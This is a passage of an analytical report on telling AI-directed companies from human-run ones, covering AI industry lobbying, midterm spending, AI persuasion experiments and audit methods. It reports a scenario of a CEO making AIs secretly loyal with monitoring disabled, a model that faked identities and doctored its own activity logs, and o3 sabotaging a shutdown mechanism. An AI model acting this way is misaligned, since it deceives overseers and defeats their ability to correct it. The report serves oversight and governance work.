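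Parts of Critch's scenario have happened on a small scale, at the German petrol stations and at the company whose developer helped replace its human decision-makers. But automating management has not yet given companies the advantage it gives them in that scenario. The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm would lose customers to almost any competent human competitor.

Assessing companies one at a time could miss Critch's scenario. Each firm could pass every check, with owners who chose its objective and could change it, even though nobody had chosen the direction of the economy as a whole. An assessor who suspected this would have to look at what automated companies buy and sell among themselves, and at whether people could still leave the system.

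### A chief executive who rules through AI

In the last scenario, a person is in charge throughout. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a leading AI developer whose chief executive fears that the government will take the company away from him. The scenario is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about rapid AI progress.

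By this time AI systems do most of the company's research, so few people see what happens there. The chief executive has private access to a version of the model that refuses nothing and keeps no records. He collects administrative permissions and tells trusted staff that he is investigating spies. With some of the monitoring switched off, his copies of the model retrain the company's other AIs to be secretly loyal to him. Those AIs then train their successors to be loyal to him too.

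The government sets up an oversight committee too late. The AIs advise the committee, persuade officials to merge competing projects into this one, and pass the tests that suspicious rivals demand. They also write the chief executive's speeches and quietly favour him on social media. He ends up holding the real power behind an elected president, without needing a coup.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over. These are personal guesses. The scenario also assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, that one company is far ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive wants power badly enough to take it.

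The project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since developers could hardly be confident that they had set an AI's goals correctly if nobody can check them. The third assumption doesn't describe late 2026, when several developers were selling models of similar ability. A rival with an equally good model would be harder to fool. The project also thinks an attentive government could prevent the plot more easily than it could prevent AI systems from acquiring unintended goals. Outside evaluators are one possible safeguard.

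In the terms used here, this is delegated concentration on an enormous scale, because the AIs do the work and the chief executive chose the aim. But the project points out that the story would look basically the same from outside if the AI were only pretending to be loyal and later turned on him. The chief executive can't inspect the AI's goals either, so he would be risking everything on a loyalty he couldn't confirm. The project hopes that this might deter someone from trying.

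## Whether firms use AI and money to keep their power

The strongest version of the claim is that people can't rein in an AI-run company because it lobbies and advertises so well that resistance makes it stronger. Firms run entirely by people have also become very hard to dislodge. An assessor needs to know how entrenched those firms became before treating political success as a sign of a capable AI.

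### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and by the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 soldiers. It also bought influence at home. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent tens of thousands of pounds on bribes while seeking a new charter. By the late eighteenth century many members of Parliament owned its shares or had made their fortunes working for it.

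The East India Company helped defeat an attempt to reform it. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill, backed by the minister Charles James Fox, to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company petitioned and campaigned against the bill, and the king let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The bill failed, and the government fell with it. A milder law in 1784 gave ministers a say over the company's political decisions but let it keep filling most of its own jobs.

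The company also resembled an AI-directed firm in that its board had lost control of it. Letters took about six months to reach India, and the company's officers there fought expensive wars of conquest that the directors in London hadn't wanted. This happened because of distance and the officers' ambition, though an investigator who knew only that the firm kept defying its board might have suspected a hidden planner. So neither political entrenchment nor a board's loss of control is by itself a sign of AI.

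The East India Company eventually lost its power. It needed a government loan to survive a financial crisis in the 1770s, Parliament later took away its trading monopolies, and the British state took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion.

### Lobbying in Washington

US law requires technology companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods, which make exact comparison impossible.

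By the watchdog's count, the three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Nvidia's spending rose fastest, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and passed the 2025 total in the first nine months of 2026.

Larger technology companies have spent this much for years. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021. Apple spent a company record of $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. Meta spent more than any of them, over $20 million in 2025. Some of the increase at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore comes from building the kind of Washington operation that their older rivals already had.

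The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on, but not the positions it took. Anthropic reported lobbying on export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity costs they create. OpenAI listed oversight of advanced models, copyright, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the amount a company declares doesn't show that its lobbying changed any public decision, and that listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supported it.

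The companies had mixed results in Washington. Amba Kak, a former FTC adviser, said the industry had resoundingly lost a fight in Congress over blocking state AI laws, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's Greek summary of a Financial Times article. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year, to $3.53 million, but in June the government used export controls to stop the release of its model Fable over cybersecurity concerns.

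Kak still thought the industry had done well that quarter, because little else had changed, and she credited its lobbying for the government's preference for mild signals over enforceable rules. She may be right, but the Trump administration had argued for light federal rules anyway, so the companies may have been lobbying for something it already wanted to do. To test whether lobbying changed policy, an assessor could look for decisions in which officials first announced one policy and then adopted another that only the lobbying companies had asked for.

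### Two AI-funded networks in the midterms

Companies and their executives spent far more on the November 2026 elections. Most of this money went through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Of the two largest AI political networks, Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and that Public First's super PAC had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta set up two super PACs of its own,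 and that a group affiliated with Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

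Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its 85 percent success rate is weak evidence of great power. If each of the 48 candidates already had an 85 percent chance of winning, about 41 would have won without its help. Some of the money clearly went to likely winners. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes Leading the Future's plan to support three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of them already endorsed by Donald Trump.

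Even candidates who seem safe can lose. One of those two, Aaron Flint in Montana, lost in November. So did Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the industry had spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Winning candidates could also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly backed the state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. The group may still have gained access to politicians who otherwise wouldn't have listened. NDTV Profit notes that access is most useful for blocking or weakening a law, since most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. But the same rule makes it hard for Leading the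 Future to get the national law it wants.

Other technology spending was no more successful. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. They think the industry's unpopularity hurt the candidates it supported. The losses don't prove that the money backfired, because a national swing to the Democrats would have beaten many of those candidates anyway. But even very large sums couldn't protect the industry's allies from voters who had turned against them.

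### New York's 12th district

The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that AI-linked committees spent more than $27 million on the race. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than twice as much supporting him. NDTV Profit puts Public First's share at $15 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, about 35 percent to 39 percent.

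The side that spent less AI money won, but Lasher was the favourite. He had the support of the district's retiring representative and the state's governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's together roughly equalled the outside spending on the other side.

The race was close enough that the attacks may have decided it, or, as some people argued, they may have helped Bores by making him better known. Polling the same voters before and after they saw the advertisements would give better evidence than the election result. Comparing the race with those in similar districts would also help, although few districts have had $27 million of AI money.

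Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening politicians elsewhere. Transformer compares the group's strategy to that of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. If the threat works, politicians will decide not to introduce some bills, and those are hard to count. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres, which suggests that the threat has limits.

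The events after Bores's defeat also fit poorly with the idea of a company that grows stronger when people resist it. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor distanced himself from the network. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

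The midterms also make it hard to treat the AI industry as a single power, because OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing networks that cancel out some of each other's efforts. Anthropic's spending may not be selfless, since it competes with OpenAI and might gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

### Whether AI did the persuading

All of this could have happened without AI, since the money bought lobbyists' time, television advertisements, text messages and direct mail. AI would matter more if it could persuade people better than the staff a company can hire.

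Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

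The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue best, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI would have answered at any point in their earlier conversations.

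| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on the scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are measured relative to the control group, and the last lead comes from a separate experiment with the coached debaters. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

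The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A company that used AI this way would therefore be almost as persuasive if the AI made things up.

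In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to a long conversation and were paid for it. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to have one such conversation, with the same effects, it would move average opinion by only about 0.2 points months later. Repeated conversations might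 have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

The public evidence that AI plays a part in corporate political influence is thin. The experiments establish that AI systems can out-argue skilled people by text, but not that companies are using them to keep their power. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election that Convos published on its own website. Accounts of the AI industry's spending in 2026 give sums, donors and results, but don't show that AI chose the messages or changed anyone's vote. Lobbying filings wouldn't show AI's role either, because filers don't have to disclose which software drafted a letter or picked a target.

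Hackenburg and colleagues also point to a less visible form of influence. If everyone argues with the help of the same few models, the companies that build them can decide which positions people can get help arguing for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists, but only in ways the model's developer allows.

### How economic weight could turn into political and cultural power

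A single lobbying campaign may matter less than a slow change in whom governments and companies depend on. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system plotting to take it. In their view, institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to listen to people.

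Kulveit and colleagues fear that changes in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce each other until people couldn't reverse them. Suppose, for example, that a government comes to depend on a few automated companies for most of its tax revenue. Its ministers have more to lose if these companies leave than if voters are unhappy, so they approve the companies' data centres and loosen the rules. The companies grow and pay for more advertising. Their AI systems also write much of what people read and watch, and after some years it seems natural to most people that the companies should get what they want, which makes the next concession easier.

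*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts much of this but disputes the outcome. It argues that if people's wages disappear, the income will go to the owners of capital, who will still be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would also have good reasons to stop competing before they lost control themselves, and honest AI advisers could warn them. The notes consider extreme concentration of power among people more likely, unless the AI systems have aims that their developers didn't intend.

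A reply, *Also very rough response*, says that the convincing versions of the argument don't depend on such aims and don't end with humans holding power. It also doubts that index funds would protect people, because indexing the whole economy is difficult. For example, an ordinary saver can't easily buy shares in an unlisted company, which might be the one growing fastest.

For someone assessing a firm today, the disagreement matters less than it seems. Even if the notes are right, a few owners could end up with most of the resources while most people lost their influence. If those owners still chose the aims of their AI systems, that would be delegated concentration. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the owners' choices would gradually matter less too, but that would be hard to see inside any one firm, as with Critch's production web.

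Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this leave out resistance. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse, whereas people usually notice what a technology is doing to them, form coalitions and push back. He expects people's anticipation of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. Societies might then change course abruptly instead of sliding into disempowerment.

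The midterms fit this objection rather well. The industry's growing wealth paid for more political spending, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but its growth also brought data centres, cyberattacks and a public backlash. Two thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. However, these voters still had jobs, and their government needed their taxes and support. "Gradual Disempowerment" is about what happens once the government no longer needs them, so one election in 2026 can't refute its argument.

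### Resistance so far, and the executives' own warnings

Governments have also pushed back, though many of their efforts haven't yet changed what the companies may do. Infobae reports that the FTC has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy policies. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter rules the EU applies to the most powerful online platforms. That month, a US judge dismissed the FTC's long-running challenge to Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta wasn't a monopolist because it competes with TikTok and YouTube.

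State laws are firmer evidence that the companies can lose. New York enacted Bores's RAISE Act in December 2025, and his defeat didn't repeal it. The industry also tried and failed to get Congress to block such laws. But in September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia agreed at the White House to regulate themselves with internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is weaker than a law. It could constrain the companies or help them avoid real constraints, depending on what happens when one of them breaks it.

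Some of the people who run AI companies have warned about concentrated power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025 that AI could easily upset the balance of power between capital and labour. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, named AI companies themselves as a source of risk, because they control the models and data centres and can influence a very large number of users.

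Such warnings are easy to make, and they can help a company look responsible or make its product seem powerful. Anthropic's donations to Public First are stronger evidence of sincerity because they total tens of millions of dollars, although Anthropic may also expect to benefit from the rules it supports. The executives worry about what people like themselves could do with AI and about what AI systems might do on their own. An assessor can't learn from their essays which of these is happening at their companies, but could ask to see the companies' logs.

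## What an inspector would check inside a firm

A firm's purchases can look the same whoever chose them, so an inspector inside the firm should concentrate on what outsiders can't see. Suppose the retailer's board hires an inspector and lets her examine any record and try any experiment that won't ruin the business. She would start with the records, because examining them disturbs nothing, and then run experiments. The table shows what she should expect to find under each reading.

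| Check | AI-assisted | Delegated | AI-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample decisions | People propose or change many of them and can stop any of them | Software decides alone, and a named person can stop it | The records can look assisted or delegated |
| Trace objectives | Each leads to a person who can explain it | Each leads to a person who can explain it | The written objective leads to a person, but the system's choices fit a different goal |
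| Reverse decisions | They stay reversed unless someone openly argues for them again | They stay reversed once someone changes the objective or rule behind them | They return in another form, or new forecasts make the reversal look like a mistake |
| Replace the model | The quality of advice changes, but the firm's direction doesn't | Details change, but the firm still pursues the same objective | The firm's direction changes, although nobody changed the objective |
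| Trace ownership and gains | Owners and managers gain | Owners and managers gain | Resources may build up where no owner or manager benefits |

### Who decided, and who could have stopped it

The inspector should take a separate sample of each kind of decision that involves a lot of money, such as 60 large purchase orders, and read the file on every takeover. The retailer changes two million prices a night, so a random sample of 60 decisions from the whole firm would be almost all price changes. For each decision she examines, she records who proposed it, who approved it, how long the approval took and who could have stopped it before the firm spent the money.

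She can then compare the records with how the firm says it works. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of its organisation chart and its rules for making decisions (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes where people can fit into such a structure. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall results. If the retailer's chart puts its buyers in the loop but each approves 400 orders an hour, they have nine seconds per order, too little time to exercise the control the chart gives them.

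The log may be false. Fourie describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The inspector should therefore check the log against records that the firm's software can't edit, such as bank statements and suppliers' copies of orders, and meet some of the people listed as approvers.

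### When nobody reverses anything

Suppose the buyers approved all 60 purchase orders exactly as the software proposed them. If they reverse a fraction p of its proposals, the chance of finding no reversals among 60 is (1 − p)^60, which equals 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. The inspector can therefore be 95 percent confident that the buyers reverse fewer than about 5 percent of proposals.

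If a sample of orders contains no reversals, the software may be very good, or the buyers may not be checking it. A careful team whose software is wrong 1 percent of the time and whose buyers catch 80 percent of its mistakes would reverse 0.8 percent of orders, so a sample of 60 would contain no reversals 62 percent of the time. A careless team whose software is wrong 5 percent of the time and whose buyers catch only 20 percent of its mistakes would reverse 1 percent of orders, and a sample of 60 would contain no reversals 55 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 62 ÷ 55, or about 1.1, so an inspector who finds no reversals learns almost nothing about which kind of team she is looking at. A much larger sample wouldn't help much either, because in 6,000 orders she would expect 48 reversals from the careful team and 60 from the careless one.

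She can learn far more by planting mistakes. Over a few weeks she adds 20 wrong recommendations to the real ones, such as an order for ten times as many kettles as the warehouse can hold, and has someone cancel any that the buyers approve. If the buyers catch 4 of the 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 6 to 44 percent. Buyers who usually caught half of such mistakes would catch 4 or fewer only about 6 times in 1,000. That result would mean the buyers are a weak check on the software and the retailer has in practice delegated its ordering to it.

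The result depends on how hard the planted mistakes are to spot. The inspector should first show them to experienced buyers who can't see the software's advice. If those buyers catch 18 of the 20, it was reasonable to expect people to catch the mistakes. She should also count how often the retailer's buyers reject good recommendations, because someone who rejected four out of five at random would catch about 16 planted mistakes without understanding any of them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the software didn't flag. To test for missed problems, the inspector could remove some genuine warnings and see whether anyone still notices the problems.

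A board considers too few takeovers for the inspector to plant 20 bad ones. Instead, she could ask the directors to write down their own views before they see the planning system's advice. *Trusting the Tool* says this also reduces over-reliance. If the directors' written views often differ from the advice, but they never disagree with it after seeing it, the planning system is probably making the decisions.

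### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A catch rate of 20 percent is plausible, even for professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion attached to 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of cases rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

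The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. A company that makes its staff justify every override, as Amazon did with its vendor managers, may therefore get fewer overrides without getting better decisions.

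Other studies found much less over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer.

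The retailer's buyers are experts at their own jobs, which is a reason for optimism, but the radiologists were experts too. The results differ too much for the inspector to assume a catch rate, so she has to measure it at this firm. She should also repeat the test, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. If the catch rate is low, training may not raise it much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge an AI that is right most of the time and found that useful help is difficult to give.

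### Who set the objective

The inspector next lists the objective of every system that spends or earns a lot of money, and finds out who set it and when. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses *tracing* to mean that a system's behaviour must lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A signature on a settings page doesn't show that the person understood how the system would behave, so the inspector could describe a few cases in which margin and sales volume conflict, ask the person who set the objective what the system will do, and then run the system to check the answer.

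The inspector won't be able to trace some objectives to anyone now at the firm who chose them. The person who set one may have left years ago, a manager may have approved wording that a chatbot wrote, or one AI agent may have given another its instructions. Most of these gaps will result from poor record-keeping, but they show where the firm has stopped choosing its own aims. At an AI developer, the inspector could ask who chose each research project that the developer says its model leads.

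The written objective is also only part of what drives a system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI's goals come from its training, instructions, prompts and accumulated memories, and that no one fully controls or observes this mixture. A clean paper trail from the planning system to the finance director therefore fits all three readings, and the inspector needs experiments to tell them apart.

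### Whether a reversal lasts

The board now reverses ten of the planning system's decisions, and the inspector watches what happens over the next six months. For each reversal, the board also has to change the target or instruction behind the decision. If a buyer cancels an order for kettles but leaves the stock target alone, the software will order them again the next night because it is still following its instructions. It would be more worrying if a takeover target came back on the board's agenda as a "strategic partnership" after the board had rejected the takeover and told the system to stop pursuing volume.

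Ten reversals that all lasted would be only mildly reassuring. By the same calculation as before, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 26 percent of such reversals fail. The board will also prefer to reverse decisions that are easy to undo, which are the least important ones.

People revive rejected plans too, so the inspector needs a comparison. Suppose the board also reverses ten similar decisions that managers made without the planning system. If six of the system's decisions come back but only one of the managers' does, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 3 percent of the time. The gap still wouldn't show who was responsible. She would have to find out whether a new forecast from the system or a manager whose bonus depends on volume brought each plan back.

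### Whether the firm's direction depends on the model

To find out where a preference for volume comes from, the inspector can test another developer's model, before it makes any real decisions, by running it alongside the current one with the same data and objective. She gives each model 200 randomly chosen cases in which one plan would earn more and the other would sell more. If the current model picks volume in 140 cases and the other model does so in 60, the gap is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the current model is probably the source of much of the preference. If both pick volume in 140 cases, the preference more likely comes from something they share, such as the data or the objective, and a person may have put it there.

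If the old model was the source of the problem but the new model solves it in an afternoon, the firm isn't AI-directed, because the owners have corrected the problem.

It isn't always clear what the inspector should replace. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent may consist of more than a model, because its goals may also depend on shared memory, the text it is working from or a group of subordinate agents. If the new model reads the old one's notes, it may continue the old one's plans, so the inspector should also test the new model without the notes. A change of direction can have innocent causes, since a better model may find better markets.

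A model may also resist replacement. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down than when told to let "yourself" be shut down. The inspector should therefore vary the wording of her instructions and make sure someone can cut the power without the model's help.

### Who owns the firm and who gains

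An inspector can learn little from a firm's ownership about which of the three readings is correct, because the owners of a profitable firm gain under all of them. A firm with an unwanted goal could pay generous dividends for years, and a growing firm that pays none and spends everything on data centres may be doing what its founder wants.

Tracing ownership shows whether anyone has the power to correct the firm. It can also reveal a person behind the AI, such as a chief executive who has secretly made the company's systems loyal to himself. The inspector should trace payments from the firm's accounts to dividends, salaries, lenders and large purchases, and ask who could redirect each one. She may reach a holding company whose owners nobody will name, but people usually hide ownership for tax or legal reasons.

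### A director who signs what the AI decides

A legislature might try to keep people in charge of companies by requiring human directors. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, already does. Steven Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, argues that laws against AI-run companies would be trivial to work around, because the AIs could make every decision with "a human frontman signing the paperwork". In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the future, nearly every country still requires human directors, but the directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work.

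One possible answer is to make directors pay for harm caused by decisions they approved without reading, so that fewer people would agree to be a frontman. But someone with no money has little to lose, so the law would also have to require insurance. Even then, courts would only hear about decisions that caused provable harm. British company law can also hold a "shadow director" responsible, meaning a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. This wouldn't help against a model, because a model isn't a legal person.

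A better answer is to test whether directors are rubber-stamping decisions by planting mistakes in the documents they are asked to sign and checking whether they catch them. A signature alone shows only that a human was present. A law could require directors of large firms to take such tests and publish the results. Byrnes's objection is strong against a rule that only requires a human signature, but weaker against one that tests whether the signer can catch mistakes.

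Competition would still put pressure on such a rule. Byrnes asks why someone would use AI to create one great business when they could create 100,000 at once. A sole human director of 100,000 companies, working 2,000 hours a year, could give each one 72 seconds a year. The law could limit how many companies one person may direct. But if the AI usually made better decisions than the director, companies with frontmen would take money from companies with attentive directors, whose owners would then have a reason to lobby for easier tests or move to a country that has none.

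### Companies with no owners, and registers that don't list them

A company might not need a frontman. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that American law already allows software to control a company with no members. A founder sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts. Bayern's argument rests on the wording of statutes, and a court might reject the arrangement. But if the arrangement works, nobody inside the company could correct the program, even if it was pursuing exactly what its founder intended.

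Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took up the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and thought it dangerous. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. He also argued that governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register, and that a company facing stricter rules can easily move its registration elsewhere.

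The US has since made it harder to find out who owns a company. As Arbel and colleagues note, many states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many smaller companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the US, so only certain foreign companies still had to report. A complete register would help an inspector by showing which companies had no owner she could question, but it wouldn't show who or what made a company's decisions.

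### Identifying AI agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that others can look up information about it. An investigator would then know where to start after an incident. An agent that breaks into a company's network won't present its identifier, so the scheme would work best if banks and online services turned away agents without one.

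Arbel and colleagues want to go further. They distinguish *thin* identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible person, from *thick* identity, which picks out an AI agent with stable goals of its own. They think the law will need both, because people can't supervise everything their agents do. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and its human owners would have to disclose who they are.

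An A-corp would act through digital keys. Whoever holds the master key can commit the company to anything legal and can give other AIs limited permissions, such as reading network settings or spending up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public register before making a payment. Each action is signed, so an inspector could trace it from the agent that acted, through whoever gave it permission, to the master key and the human owner. She could then complete her first check, finding out who approved each decision, in minutes and without relying on the company's own logs.

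Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop coherent goals without anyone designing them. They argue that AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals, so an AI with the master key will share control only with AIs that want the same things. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail. This is plausible but untested, and even a coherent A-corp could pursue something its owner never wanted. Arbel and colleagues accept that this may happen, and rely on lawsuits and the threat of losing assets to keep A-corps within the law. They also suggest that an owner might pay the AIs by letting them spend part of the profits on their own goals.

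A-corps would also do little about the case that is hardest to detect, because the rules would apply only to AIs that deal with the outside world. If a planning system used slanted forecasts to mislead a retailer's directors into a takeover, the directors would approve the deal in their own names, and the system would not have to sign anything.

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks that most countries could make AI systems legal persons but that none should at present, because people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a driverless car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could argue that the car, which might own nothing, should pay for the damage. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require companies to set money aside for possible harm.

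The two sides are closer than they seem. Chesterman would allow special companies for AI systems if they proved necessary, as long as any limit on liability was transparent. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's losses to the value of their stake, but they want courts to hold owners personally liable if an A-corp has too little money or serves as a cover for fraud. The two sides now mainly disagree about how much an owner should lose when an AI causes harm the owner couldn't reasonably have prevented.

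### What current rules let anyone see

No American or European law gives a public inspector a general right to make these checks at an ordinary retailer. A retailer's board can order them, and courts and regulators can demand records once a case begins. AI developers face more scrutiny, but mainly over the safety of their models rather than who runs the company.

The strictest American example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, developers of the largest models will have to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report,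 with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and security, and the unredacted version is exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the act the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

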